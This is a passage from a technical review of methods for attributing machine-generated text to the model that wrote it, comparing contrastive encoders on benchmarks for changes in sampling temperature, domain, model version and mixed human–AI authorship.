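Beigi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Attribution in LLM-Generated Disinformation*, tested attribution on false news stories by ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The models had been instructed to paraphrase an existing false story, rewrite it, or produce an open-ended text from it. Beigi and colleagues treat each of these prompting methods as a domain and aim for an encoder that is invariant to the method, meaning that it gives a model's texts similar embeddings whichever instruction produced them.

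The collection had about 5,400 texts, or 600 for each combination of model and prompting method, before a filter removed those with below-average similarity in meaning. The training loss adds a supervised contrastive term to cross-entropy, much as Contra-X does. It does not mention the prompting method. Any two texts by the same model are positives, so when the training data covers two prompting methods, the loss pulls a model's paraphrases toward its rewrites. The baselines were BERT and DeBERTa classifiers trained with cross-entropy alone. Accuracy on the unseen prompting method, in per cent, was:

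| Prompting methods in training | Unseen method | BERT | DeBERTa | BERT with contrastive term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, open-ended | Paraphrasing | 54.8 | 18.7 | 59.1 |
| Paraphrasing, open-ended | Rewriting | 68.9 | 78.9 | 70.8 |
| Paraphrasing, rewriting | Open-ended | 54.1 | 38.1 | 59.7 |

DeBERTa scored 18.7%, well below the 33.3% expected from guessing among three models, so it must have learned features that pointed to one model in its training texts and to another in the paraphrases. The argument for attribution has to rule out this failure. The contrastive term was never tried with DeBERTa, which remained the best method on rewriting.

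Beigi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of more than 7% on unseen prompting methods. The average gain over BERT was about 4 percentage points. They chose the loss's temperature using the setting where open-ended texts are the target, which may have improved the result in that setting.

The gain seems more likely to come from a general improvement in the embeddings than from invariance to the prompt. In six other tests, the training data contained only one prompting method, so no positive pair could join two methods. The contrastive term still raised accuracy by 3.9 points on average, the same as in the three tests with two methods. Beigi and colleagues' maps do show tighter clusters for each model and less division by prompting method, but some division remains.

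Like Modarres and colleagues, they found that a model is easier to identify when it has more freedom in what it writes. When BERT was trained and tested on the same prompting method, it was right on 79.4% of open-ended texts, 72.1% of rewrites and 58.2% of paraphrases. The experiment weakly supports the premise that contrastive training captures a model's habits rather than the prompt. Adding the contrastive term improved on BERT's accuracy in every test, but a new instruction still lowered accuracy in most of them.

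### Separate encoders for style and content

Contrastive training with a single encoder leaves style and content in one vector. Man, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, use two encoders. They first train a style encoder contrastively on 27.4 million texts by 1.3 million human authors. The negatives are texts by other authors that share many words with the anchor. They then add a content encoder and a language model. The language model reconstructs each text from its style and content vectors. It also predicts whether two style vectors come from the same author and whether two content vectors concern similar topics, and generates a written explanation for each prediction. The pairs for this second stage include texts by one author on different topics and texts by different authors on similar topics.

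Separating style from topic helped a great deal with human authors but much less in the few-shot test on AI text. On a collection of five kinds of web text, the correct author was among the top eight candidates 72.2% of the time, compared with 52.7% after the contrastive stage alone and 58.3% for a version with one shared encoder. On AI text, with five texts, the average score rose from 0.901 to 0.935 for a single target model and from 0.870 to 0.874 for several. On scientific abstracts, it fell from 0.887 to 0.854 for a single target model and from 0.830 to 0.744 for several. The gains were probably smaller because human and AI texts in each domain of this test cover similar subjects, so there was less topic to remove.

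Two studies from November 2026 suggest that it may not be possible to separate style completely from content. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) assumes that the two are only partly separate in a language model's internal activations. Its method uses statements with neutral style to find activation directions that mainly reflect content, and suppresses those directions while a small add-on to the model learns an author's style.

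*Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) compared six embeddings used for style by reducing each to 96 main directions and measuring how its variation is spread over them. The spreads were very similar, and StyleDistance, which is designed to be independent of content, had almost exactly the same spread as SADIRI. The study takes this as a sign that the embeddings capture overlapping features, but the evidence is weak because two embeddings can have the same spread while responding to different features.

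These methods learned style from human authors. They show that topic-controlled pairs and separate encoders reduce an encoder's dependence on content, but they do not test whether the same changes would improve encoders such as DeTeCtive or OTBDetector, which are trained on labels of which language model wrote each text.

### Format as a rival explanation

Format can identify a model even when all the candidates answer the same prompts. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) tests classifiers that identify which AI system wrote a product recommendation. Given the first 800 characters of each answer, a classifier using 24 formatting statistics was 95.8% accurate, compared with 97.8% for one using short sequences of text. The most useful statistics included the rate of citations in square brackets, the average sentence length and the share of digits. Answer length alone did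 no better than always naming the most common system (31.7%), and hiding the brand names changed the text classifier's accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

According to the study, its formatting result reflects the harness as well as the system. The harness, the software through which researchers send prompts and collect answers, can affect features such as citations. A company could change these features without changing the model, and someone who pastes an answer into an email may accidentally delete them.

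Contrastive encoders evidently do not need headings, lists or markdown, since they scored near-perfectly on MAABench under training conditions with texts that had none. Those texts still contain punctuation and paragraph breaks, though. A more direct test would be to train a contrastive encoder on ordinary chatbot answers and then strip the test texts step by step, as Modarres and colleagues did with their simpler classifiers.

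## Attribution when the kind of text changes

A model's wording habits are useful for attribution only if they persist when the model writes in a different way or on different subjects. OpenTuringBench tests this with a fixed list of sources. La Cava and Tagarelli trained every method on the same news articles, then changed how or what the models wrote. The table gives the attribution F1 scores of the two contrastive methods, ordered roughly from the easiest change to the hardest. Each test has eight sources, including humans, except the essay test, which has no human texts.

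| Test texts | OTBDetector | DeTeCtive |
|---|---|---|
| News, same settings as in training | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| News, temperature 0.7 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| News, temperature 1.0 | 0.838 | 0.886 |
| News, each model rewriting its own articles | 0.871 | 0.864 |
| Essays | 0.510 | 0.456 |
| Human news articles, revised by a model | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Human news articles, continued by a model | 0.148 | 0.096 |

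### Sampling randomness and rewriting

A language model gives each possible next token a score z, and the software then draws one token at random, favouring those with high scores. Before applying the softmax, the software divides every score by the temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose three candidate words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The probability of drawing the top word is 67% at T = 1, 77% at T = 0.7 and almost 100% at T = 0.01. Over ten such choices, the probability of drawing the top word every time is about 2% at T = 1 and 7% at T = 0.7.

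La Cava and Tagarelli generated the training articles at T = 0.01, so the encoders learned from texts in which each model almost always used its favourite wording. At 0.7 the methods still attributed 98.3% of texts correctly. At 1.0, OTBDetector was wrong on 15.5% of texts and DeTeCtive on 11.0%. (La Cava and Tagarelli's discussion calls OTBDetector the best method at this temperature, but their own results put DeTeCtive ahead.)

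The errors at T = 1 are mostly confusions between models. A version of OTBDetector trained only for detection still scored 0.974 at that temperature, so the texts remained easy to recognise as AI-written. This is probably because a high temperature replaces some of each model's usual words with less typical ones, which reduces the differences between models more than the difference between models and people.

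Ko and colleagues repeated the test with a larger encoder, derived from a seven-billion-parameter model, but accuracy did not improve. Both contrastive methods attributed 84.4% of the texts correctly across the two higher temperatures. Training on texts from several temperatures might help, but neither study tried it. MAABench uses a temperature of 0.7 for both training and testing, so its scores do not measure how well a method handles a change in temperature.

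Rewriting lowers accuracy about as much as generating text at the highest temperature does. La Cava and Tagarelli had each model rewrite its own articles to be more coherent and readable, allowing changes to structure, style and tone but not meaning. OTBDetector correctly attributed 87.7% of the rewritten articles. The same model wrote both versions, so the correct attribution is clear. Accuracy also fell when Modarres and colleagues used a different model to paraphrase the text. Rewriting therefore lowers accuracy, but many of the original model's writing patterns remain.

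### From news to essays, and from four domains to two others

OTBDetector attributed 54.8% of the essays correctly, compared with about 14% for guessing. The version trained for detection still recognised 96.3% of them as AI-written. As with temperature, changing the kind of text mainly affected how well the detector could tell models apart.

The same kind of method did far better on MAABench. After training on four domains, DeTeCtive correctly attributed 94.69% of patent abstracts and Stack Exchange questions, and OTBDetector 94.89%. These figures are averages over three training runs, and single runs ranged from 94.2% to 95.5%. Both methods reached 99.5% under training conditions, so the error rate was about ten times higher on the new domains. In detection on the new domains, DeTeCtive had an AUROC of 0.986 and OTBDetector 0.994.

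The two benchmarks differ in several ways that could explain the gap:

| | OpenTuringBench | MAABench |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 1 | 4 |
| Test domains | Essays | Patents, Stack Exchange |
| Sources | 7 open models, some with a common ancestor | 5 model families |
| Temperature of the training texts | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| Length limit in the prompts | None | 90 to 220 words |
| Average length by source | 342 to 585 words | 162 to 199 words |
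| Encoder for OTBDetector | Longformer | Derived from a 7-billion-parameter model |
| OTBDetector's accuracy on new domains | 54.8% | 94.9% |

The most obvious possible explanation is the number of training domains. An encoder trained only on news can succeed by learning habits specific to news, such as how Gemma opens an article or quotes a witness. With four training domains, a feature has to work in all of them to be equally useful. But training on several domains does not guarantee good results on new ones. DeTeCtive lost much of its accuracy on unfamiliar MAGE domains after training on nine others, though its errors there were mainly on human texts.

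Differences in text length may also cause errors when the kind of text changes. In OpenTuringBench's training set, Gemma's articles average 342 words and NeuralChat's 585, so length is a strong clue to the source. An encoder that relied on this clue will misattribute the models' essays if they do not differ in length in the same way. MAABench applies the same length limit and the same ban on headings and lists to every domain, so the clues that remain in its training texts are more likely to carry over. In this respect, its domain shift is milder than OpenTuringBench's, although its prompts for the new domains also give the model a role to play.

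The encoder is probably not the cause of the drop in accuracy. Ko and colleagues reran both methods on OpenTuringBench, without its human label, using their MAABench encoder. Accuracy on the essays was 56.6% for DeTeCtive and 47.9% for OTBDetector, about 40 points below their results on MAABench. The essays contain enough evidence to identify the model, because Ko and colleagues' method, ATLAS, attributed 95.7% of them correctly after training on the same news articles.

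Separating the other explanations would take experiments that change one feature at a time. The easiest is to train on a single MAABench domain and test on patents and Stack Exchange. Each domain has about 7,500 training texts per family, and DeTeCtive reached 94% on the new domains with only 5,000 per family drawn from all four training domains. A much lower score after training on one domain would therefore suggest that the lack of variety was responsible. OTBDetector would be a poor choice because it needs more data. Testing the effects of temperature and length would require regenerating OpenTuringBench's articles at a temperature of 0.7 and with a word limit.

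Ko and colleagues' rerun also reversed the ranking of the two methods on essays, where OTBDetector had originally led in accuracy by 54.8% to 45.4%. The ranking may depend on the encoders. OTBDetector's Longformer reads far more of a long article than DeTeCtive's usual encoder, which stops at about 512 tokens, but in the rerun both methods used the same encoder and read up to 1,024 tokens. Ko and colleagues also changed OTBDetector's triplet selection and margin, and reported one training run per method. A nine-point gap in either direction is therefore weak evidence that one contrastive loss transfers better than the other, especially since the two methods performed equally well on MAABench's new domains.

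### Texts with two authors

In OpenTuringBench's two hardest tests, each model revises or continues human news articles. The test sets also include the human class, and the correct label for a mixed text is the model that revised or continued it.

OTBDetector's accuracy was 31.5% on the revision test and 23.8% on the continuation test. About an eighth of the texts in each test are human. If OTBDetector recognised all the human texts, it attributed about 22% of the model-revised texts and 13% of the model-continued texts to the right model. Guessing among the seven models would give 14%.

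Most of the continued texts probably received the human label. On the same texts, the detection version of OTBDetector had an accuracy of 15.6%, which is what a detector would score if it labelled every human text correctly but only about 4% of the continuations as AI-written. The human articles average 507 words, so if a continued text begins with the original article, an encoder that reads only the first 512 tokens may never reach the model's part. The Longformer can read all of it, but averaging the token vectors still blends the human's and the model's writing into one embedding. When Ko and colleagues reran the methods without the human label, OTBDetector still attributed only 30.9% of the revised and continued texts correctly, and DeTeCtive 27.5%.

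These scores partly reflect a decision about what "the source" means. Suppose a student writes a 500-word essay and asks Llama to correct it, and Llama changes 50 words. Under OpenTuringBench's convention, Llama is the source and the answer "human" is an error, although the student wrote 90% of the words and supplied all the ideas. Counting words would make the student the source. But if Llama rewrote every sentence without changing the argument, counting words would make Llama the source, even though the ideas would still be the student's.

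The right definition depends on the purpose. A university may want to know whether a student used AI at all, while someone investigating a false news story may want to know which model produced it, even if a person then edited it. Neither needs to attribute the whole text to a single author. Ko and colleagues suggest, as future work, identifying which source contributed each part. This would suit a continued text, where one author takes over from the other at some point, better than a revised one, where both may have shaped the same sentence.

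### A separate class for mixed texts

Another solution is to give mixed texts their own class. *FAID* (Ta, Van and colleagues, 2025) collected 83,350 texts in English and Vietnamese, mostly student theses and research abstracts. Humans wrote some, models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama families wrote others, and the rest are human texts that one of these models polished, continued or paraphrased. All three kinds of collaboration get the same label, however much of the text the model wrote.

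FAID extends DeTeCtive's ordered contrastive loss to these classes. For a text by one AI family, the similarities should rank as follows:

same family > any AI > mixed, same family > mixed, any family > human

For example, a text that GPT wrote alone should lie closest to other GPT texts, then to texts by Gemini, then to human texts that GPT polished, then to human texts that Gemini polished, and finally to texts that people wrote alone. The loss at each level has the same form as DeTeCtive's, again with an added cross-entropy term. The encoder is XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. At test time, the method compares a text with the stored texts using a fuzzy nearest-neighbour rule, which gives the text a degree of membership in each class instead of one vote per neighbour.

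FAID separated human, AI and mixed texts well on material like its training data, but not in a new domain:

| Test texts | Accuracy, three classes |
|---|---|
| Same domains and model families as in training | 95.58% |
| New model families (Qwen, Mistral, Gemma) | 93.31% |
| New domain (essays for the IELTS English test) | 62.78% |
| New domain and new model families | 66.55% |

FAID scored 33 points lower on a new domain but only 2 points lower on new model families. Part of the reason is that the three labels still apply when the model is new, because a text by Qwen is still an AI text. The change of domain was large, from academic writing to essays by language learners, and the training data covered only two domains. FAID did beat an ordinary RoBERTa classifier, which scored 52.83% on the new domain. However, Ta and colleagues add texts from unfamiliar domains to FAID's reference set,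 and the classifier had no such help, so the contrastive training does not necessarily explain the difference.

Identifying the AI family was harder than separating the three classes, even without a domain shift. With five labels (human and the four families), FAID reached 79.64% accuracy and the RoBERTa classifier 75.96%. On two other collections, FAID reached 90.89% and 89.96%, at most one percentage point above the classifier. Ta and colleagues did not test family attribution on the IELTS essays, so their experiments show that contrastive training can accommodate mixed texts, but not that it can identify the model behind them in a new domain.

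Two smaller tests came closer to real use. In the first, five volunteers used ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama 3.1 freely to write abstracts and passages for theses, adjusting their prompts and lightly editing the results. FAID's accuracy on these 200 texts was 88.5%. In the second, its accuracy was 84.8% on 400 mixed texts that annotators had corrected and refined by hand. These results suggest that ordinary editing lowers accuracy less than a change of domain does, but the volunteers wrote in the genres that FAID had trained on.

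### Contrastive training as an addition to other detectors

Contrastive training can also support a detector whose main evidence is the probabilities that language models assign to a text's tokens. In *SENTRA* (Plyler, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two versions of Falcon, a seven-billion-parameter language model, compute the probability of each token in the text. A small transformer then learns to distinguish human from AI text using only these two sequences of probabilities.

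Before it learns from labelled texts, this transformer is trained contrastively on 600,000 unlabelled web documents. The transformer computes one embedding of each document from the probabilities, and a frozen RoBERTa encoder computes another from the words. The two embeddings of the same document form the positive pair, and the embeddings of the other documents in the batch are the negatives. Because this step uses no source labels, it only teaches the transformer to capture some of what the text encoder already represents, not to separate authors.

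Plyler and colleagues then trained the detector on labelled texts, leaving out one domain at a time. Its average AUROC on the left-out domains was 0.925 for RAID (a large detection benchmark that includes altered texts), 0.930 for M4GT (an extension of M4) and 0.942 for MAGE. A RoBERTa classifier scored 0.909, 0.882 and 0.883.

The contrastive step contributed little of this advantage. On M4GT, the same detector had an average AUROC of 0.928 without it, 0.002 lower than with it, so most of the improvement over RoBERTa came from using probabilities instead of words. The step had a clearer effect on the hardest domain, where it raised AUROC from 0.839 to 0.871. It may have helped the detector avoid its worst failures, but these results are for detection, and an encoder that never compares models by label won't necessarily separate them.

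Kulatilleke, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026), in *T5-CSBoost*, do use source labels. They start from T5-Sentinel, in which the model T5 reads a text and then generates a token that stands for its source. They keep this next-token objective and add a triplet loss on the embeddings inside T5's decoder, the part that generates the token. They report state-of-the-art attribution on OpenLLMText, a collection of texts by several models, and state-of-the-art results on MAGE's tests with unseen domains and models and with paraphrased texts. MAGE's tests measure detection, so the result on unseen domains is not an attribution result.

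### Books

Longer texts should be easier to attribute because they offer more evidence. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Wrote the Book?* with 325 books, averaging 49,000 words, by ten recent models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models. Each model wrote an outline, then wrote the book segment by segment from the outline, the previous segment and a running summary. DeTeCtive cannot take a whole book as input, so it processed each one in chunks.

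Shetty and colleagues' test of new genres is stricter than the domain tests in OpenTuringBench and MAABench because they chose the training genres separately for each model. The training set might therefore contain science fiction by Claude but none by GPT, and an encoder that learned to associate science fiction with Claude would misattribute GPT's science fiction. In the other two benchmarks, every source covers the same domains in training, so a new domain does not point to any particular source.

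| DeTeCtive's macro-F1 | Training genres | New genres |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 35 training books per model | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 3 to 5 training books per model | 0.53 | 0.27 |

With many training books, the drop of 0.10 is modest and uncertain, since the score on new genres had a standard deviation of 0.11 over three random splits. A much simpler classifier based on short word and character sequences dropped only from 0.96 to 0.92. With few training books, DeTeCtive did badly even on familiar genres. Shetty and colleagues set a confidence threshold and counted any text below it as a miss, which lowers these scores.

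Three to five books of average length contain 147,000 to 245,000 words, and the 1,000 MAABench texts per family with which DeTeCtive reached 96% accuracy contain roughly 185,000, so the amount of text does not explain the poor result with few books. The confidence threshold, the longer list of models and the close relatives among them all make the book test harder, but the books' lack of variety is probably another reason. A thousand short texts cover 1,000 subjects, while a few books cover a few plots, with the same characters and places throughout. Two chunks of one novel therefore make an easy positive pair, because they can be matched by their shared content instead of their style. For training, many short texts on different subjects may be more useful than a few long ones.

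### Other languages and program code

Most of the evidence comes from English texts. OpenTuringBench and Shetty and colleagues' books are entirely in English, and MAABench's human texts come from English-language collections. FAID separated human, AI and mixed texts with 96.41% accuracy in English and 94.42% in Vietnamese, but its encoder had trained on both languages, so the small gap is weak evidence about languages missing from the training data. The study that added sources one at a time also reached 86% on Chinese abstracts, but it used labelled Chinese texts from every source.

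*Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2026) extended attribution benchmarks to several languages. A new language changes more than a new domain does, because the features an encoder learned from English, such as contractions, may not exist in the other language. Training on English texts and testing on Vietnamese texts from the same models would measure how much of a model's style is independent of language, but FAID's experiments trained on both languages.

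None of the collections in this section contains program code. Even MAABench's Stack Exchange texts are questions written in prose. The results of Modarres and colleagues suggest that code may be harder to attribute than prose, because their classifier did worst on tasks that fixed much of the content and structure, and a programming language also fixes much of both. Code by different programmers and models can still differ in variable names, comments and the division into functions, so an encoder could learn from these differences. The chunks of text used as evidence would have to come from code, though, because training on news or reviews would not teach an encoder to respond to them.

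## Attribution when the model is new

Developers release models faster than researchers can collect training texts, so an attribution system soon has to handle text by models missing from its training data. Papers call all such models "unseen", but the term covers four situations with different correct answers.

| The new model is | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A larger sibling of a listed model | Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, after training on the 8-billion version | The same family |
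| A later version in a listed family | GPT-5.4, after training on GPT-5 | The same family |
| From no listed family | Yi-1.5, after training on seven other models | None of the listed sources |
| Trained on another model's outputs | Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on answers by GPT-5 | Student, base model or teacher, depending on the purpose |

### A larger sibling

OpenTuringBench's size test replaces the smaller versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with 70-billion-parameter ones. The other six sources, including humans, stay the same, so only about a quarter of the test texts come from a model absent from training. La Cava and Tagarelli report an F1 score of 0.995 for OTBDetector, almost the same as under training conditions, but 0.742 for DeTeCtive. When Ko and colleagues reran the test in 2026, DeTeCtive attributed 99.36% of the texts correctly and OTBDetector 99.11%.

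The two studies used different encoders, and the rerun left out the human texts. Neither difference is likely to have caused the 25-point gap, because three ordinary classifiers with small encoders scored between 0.977 and 0.985 in the original test.

DeTeCtive's other scores in the original test, a precision of 0.990 and a recall of 0.742, suggest a scoring fault. In a closed-set test, every misattributed text lowers the precision of the source it is wrongly assigned to. With eight sources of equal size and 26% of texts misattributed, average precision can be at most about 0.92, reached when all the errors go to one source.

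The reported numbers would fit if the six unchanged sources scored about 0.99 and the two enlarged models scored zero, since 6/8 × 0.99 ≈ 0.742. Mismatched label names could cause this, for example if the scoring script compared the prediction "Llama 8B" with the label "Llama 70B". This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, but it makes the rerun's figure more credible than the reported one. La Cava and Tagarelli also describe the losses in the size test as milder than those from raising the temperature, but a fall to 0.742 is not milder.

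The rerun's averages include five unchanged models. If accuracy on texts by those models stayed at about 99.8%, both methods correctly attributed about 98% of the texts by the larger models.

Earlier work had suggested that models of different sizes in the same family write alike. In *From Text to Source*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2023) trained a DeBERTa classifier on 800 texts from each of dozens of open models. Its F1 score for identifying the exact model among 44 was only 17.7%, and it mostly confused models from the same family, especially those adjacent in size.

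With 12 family labels, the classifier's F1 score was still only 37%. Most of those models were not trained as chat assistants, and their training data overlapped heavily. The classifier often confused GPT-2 with Cerebras-GPT, which is from another company but uses GPT-2's architecture and was trained partly on an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. The assistants in OpenTuringBench have more distinct styles, and the larger Llama and Qwen models were released alongside the smaller ones after similar training. A change in size alone is therefore the mildest of the four situations.

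### A later version of a known family

A new version is usually trained on new data and fine-tuned again, so its style can change much more. MAABench measures this by training on one version of each family and testing on three later ones. The table gives Ko and colleagues' average attribution results, in per cent, and the AUROC of the same two methods when trained for detection.

| Test texts | DeTeCtive, accuracy | OTBDetector, accuracy | DeTeCtive, detection | OTBDetector, detection |
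|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 99.51 | 99.50 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| New domains | 94.69 | 94.89 | 0.986 | 0.994 |
| New versions | 70.60 | 70.20 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| New domains and new versions | 63.32 | 63.48 | 0.980 | 0.968 |

The attribution error rate rose from 0.5% to about 30% on text from new model versions, roughly six times the error rate on new domains. Accuracy fell by 5 points when only the domain changed, by 29 when only the version changed, and by 36 when both changed, slightly more than the sum of the separate losses. Accuracy was still well above the 20% expected from guessing, so much of a model family's style carries over to new versions, but not enough to attribute a single text reliably.

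Detection got only slightly worse. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, DeTeCtive still caught 99.8% of the texts by new versions, and 93.5% when the domain was also new. The new versions' texts therefore still resemble AI writing, though they are less like those of their predecessors.

Ko and colleagues broke the errors down by family only for their own method, ATLAS, which was 84.3% accurate on new versions. Its errors were mostly texts by Gemini and GPT that it attributed to Claude:

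| True family | Attributed to Claude, new versions | Attributed to Claude, new domains and versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 32.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT | 13.7% | 24.2% |

ATLAS recognised more than 92% of Claude's texts in both tests, and at least 76% of those by Mistral and Llama. OTBDetector was less accurate than ATLAS on every later version except the newest GPT model, where the two were within 1.5 points. Both became less accurate as the versions moved further from the training version. OTBDetector may also confuse Gemini with Claude, but it made twice as many errors overall, so it probably makes other mistakes too.

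The choice of training versions may explain why so many texts are attributed to Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in 2026, whereas the other four training models date from 2024 and 2025. An encoder or a likelihood model could therefore learn to associate "Claude" with features that many 2026 models share. Such features probably exist, since the 2026 models in Rudnicka's study differed as a group from the 2024 ones. The dates would also help explain Claude's high recall, since its later versions came out within months of Opus 4.6, while Llama 4 came out about a year after Llama 3. Training on versions of the same age from every family would test this explanation.

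A new version of a model can be nearer to another family's centroid than to its own. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for a habit that every GPT version shares and one for a habit specific to GPT-5. The GPT centroid is (1, 2) and the Claude centroid is (−1, −2). A later GPT model has the shared habit but not the GPT-5 one, so its texts have the embedding (1, −2). Their cosine similarity is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6 to the GPT centroid and (−1 + 4)/5 = 0.6 to the Claude centroid.

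The second habit separated GPT-5 from Claude better than the first, and nothing in the training discouraged the encoder from giving it more weight. If the training set had included several versions per family, the second habit would have varied within GPT, and the contrastive loss would have reduced its influence. DeTeCtive's same-company level serves this purpose, but MAABench does not use it.

### Gradual or sudden change

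Detection research has studied version changes for longer than attribution research has. *M4* (2023) compared the answers ChatGPT gave in March and September 2023 to the same Reddit questions. It reports that a detector trained on the March answers also worked on the September ones, and concludes that detectors may remain effective on newer generators, though this comparison covered only one model over six months.

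*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu et al., 2025) contains texts from 29 versions of seven model families, including developers' updates and fine-tuned and pruned variants of Llama 2 (pruning removes parameters to make a model smaller). Each version wrote 150 texts for each of five datasets, including news, stories and medical answers. All 14 detectors tested had trouble with some later versions. Fast-DetectGPT, which scores a text by a fixed language model's word probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.91 on Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) but only 0.65 on Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024).

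Yu and colleagues summarise each detector's results on a family in one number:

Φ = 100 × μ / (σ + 1)

Here μ is the average change in AUROC from the base version to the other versions, and σ is the standard deviation of those changes. A detector whose AUROC falls by 0.20 on each of the other versions scores −20. If the losses are instead 0, 0.20 and 0.40, the average is the same but σ is 0.16, and the score is about −17. So when AUROC falls on average, the formula gives the more erratic detector a better score, although a user would probably prefer a predictable loss. The AUROC on each version is more informative than this score.

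For detectors that train on labelled texts, Yu and colleagues recommend including the first version of each model family in the training set, which improved results on later versions. MAABench also trains on an early version of each family. Its detection scores on new versions are excellent, but its attribution scores show that training on an early version is not enough to tell families apart.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (October 2026) tested the detection of scientific abstracts that 23 model versions from three vendors had rewritten. Detection weakened at a few transitions between versions, which were also the ones with the largest changes in vocabulary, rather than steadily with the age of the model.

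If attribution behaves similarly, retraining on a fixed schedule would often happen too early or too late, and it would be better to test the system on a sample of text from every new release. MAABench has only three later versions per family, too few to distinguish a steady decline from one or two sudden drops.

The study also warns that an updated detector needs testing on text from earlier model versions, because writers still use old models and published articles contain text by many versions. The same applies to attribution, where replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 in the reference set could improve results on new texts and worsen them on last year's.

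### A model from no listed family

Contrastive training might separate an encoder's sources widely enough for a detector to reject texts from sources it was not trained on, although it does not teach the encoder to recognise such texts. OTBDetector's eight sources lie so far apart that a text halfway between two centroids has a similarity of only about 0.65 to each. Texts by the same source have an average similarity of 0.975, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject the halfway text but few texts by the listed sources. The threshold would not help if the encoder placed a new model's texts close to one of the centroids, and whether it does so needs to be tested.

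OpenTuringBench's test with Yi-1.5 does not settle this, because La Cava and Tagarelli list only two classes for it, human and machine, with no "none of these" option. The scores are also hard to interpret. OTBDetector had a precision of 0.999, recall of 0.595 and F1 of 0.663, while DeTeCtive had a precision of 0.999 and recall and F1 of 0.494. In a two-way test, every AI text mistaken for a human one would lower the precision of the human label, so precision could not stay near 1 with so many errors.

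The numbers fit a different rule, in which a Yi text counts as correct only if the method gives it one particular label, presumably Llama, whose architecture Yi shares. If about half the texts are human and both methods recognised all the human ones, OTBDetector gave that label to about a fifth of the Yi texts and DeTeCtive to almost none. Random guessing among the seven models would give that label to one in seven Yi texts. Under either rule, the test does not measure whether a method can tell when a text comes from a model that is not on the list.

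Shetty and colleagues used their collection of AI-written books to test whether attribution methods can reject text from an unfamiliar model. They removed one of the ten models from training at a time and asked each method to attribute that model's books. A method was right if its confidence fell below a threshold. They chose the threshold on two extra books from each model still in training, to balance rejections against correct attributions. With 10 to 35 training books per model, DeTeCtive's macro-F1 fell from 0.95 on familiar models and genres to 0.49 on the missing model. The standard deviation over three random splits was 0.22, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

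Part of the loss comes from confusion between models of the same family. The ten models include two each from GPT, Gemini and Qwen, so when one of these six was missing, the other model from its family stayed on the list. DeTeCtive often attributed the missing model's books to that other model, and its score rose when Shetty and colleagues counted such answers as correct. Attributing GPT-4.1's books to GPT-5.1 is an error in this test, but the corresponding answer would be right in MAABench. Only DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Claude had no model from the same family among the other nine, and a score for those four alone would measure rejection more cleanly.

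DeTeCtive did much worse on books by ten human authors, scoring 0.16. The training set contained no human books, so the right answer was again "none". The low score means that DeTeCtive attributed at least some of the books to a language model, which is the error that matters most to an author accused of using AI.

Shetty and colleagues' own method avoided it completely, with a score of 1.00. The method, which is unrelated to the TRACE of Wang and colleagues despite having the same name, does not train an encoder on source labels. It works as follows:

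1. GPT-2 reads the book, and the method records at each token how uncertain GPT-2 is about what comes next, measured as entropy.
2. It counts how often each pair of successive entropy values occurs and smooths the counts into a map of 50 by 50 cells.
3. It compares the map with those of the known books and picks the most similar one, unless the similarity is below the threshold.

Shetty and colleagues suggest that the method generalises because it builds its map without attribution labels. This is plausible, since contrastive training keeps the features that separate the sources in its training data and may discard those that would distinguish a new one. On missing language models, however, the method scored 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.20, which is not clearly better than DeTeCtive's 0.49. It also needs long texts, and Shetty and colleagues leave texts of fewer than 10,000 tokens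 as an open problem.

Rejecting a text still leaves its source unidentified, until someone obtains labelled texts by the new model and adds them to the reference set.

### Privately tuned models

A privately tuned model belongs to a known family, but nobody outside the organisation that tuned it has seen its texts. Anyone can fine-tune an open model on their own documents, and there were more than 60,000 such derivatives of Llama by 2024. *PhantomHunter* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 on 11.3 million tokens of scientific abstracts reduced the accuracy of one detector, SeqXGPT, by 41%.

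PhantomHunter uses contrastive training to find what a model and its derivatives have in common. Three base models (Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral, each with seven billion parameters) compute the probability of every token in the text, and a small network turns these probabilities into an embedding. The contrastive loss treats texts from the same family as positives, whether the base model or a derivative wrote them, and all other texts as negatives. A classifier then estimates the probability of each family, and three specialised detectors, one per family, predict whether the text is AI-written. The final score is the average of their predictions, weighted by the family probabilities.

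Shi and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on different subjects and used the models tuned on computer science abstracts or financial answers only for testing. The table gives macro-F1 scores in per cent. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute and trains a small set of added weights.

| Task of the tuned models | Fine-tuning | Detection, PhantomHunter | Detection, DeTeCtive | Naming the family, PhantomHunter |
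|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | Full | 96.24 | 84.35 | 81.28 |
| Scientific abstracts | LoRA | 97.14 | 92.61 | 72.57 |
| Answers to questions | Full | 96.98 | 94.19 | 67.56 |
| Answers to questions | LoRA | 96.40 | 90.87 | 61.10 |

Removing the contrastive loss lowered PhantomHunter's detection scores by about 3 points. Naming the family was much harder than detection, even with only three families to choose from. Scores for single families ranged from 47.56 for Llama to 97.81 for Gemma.

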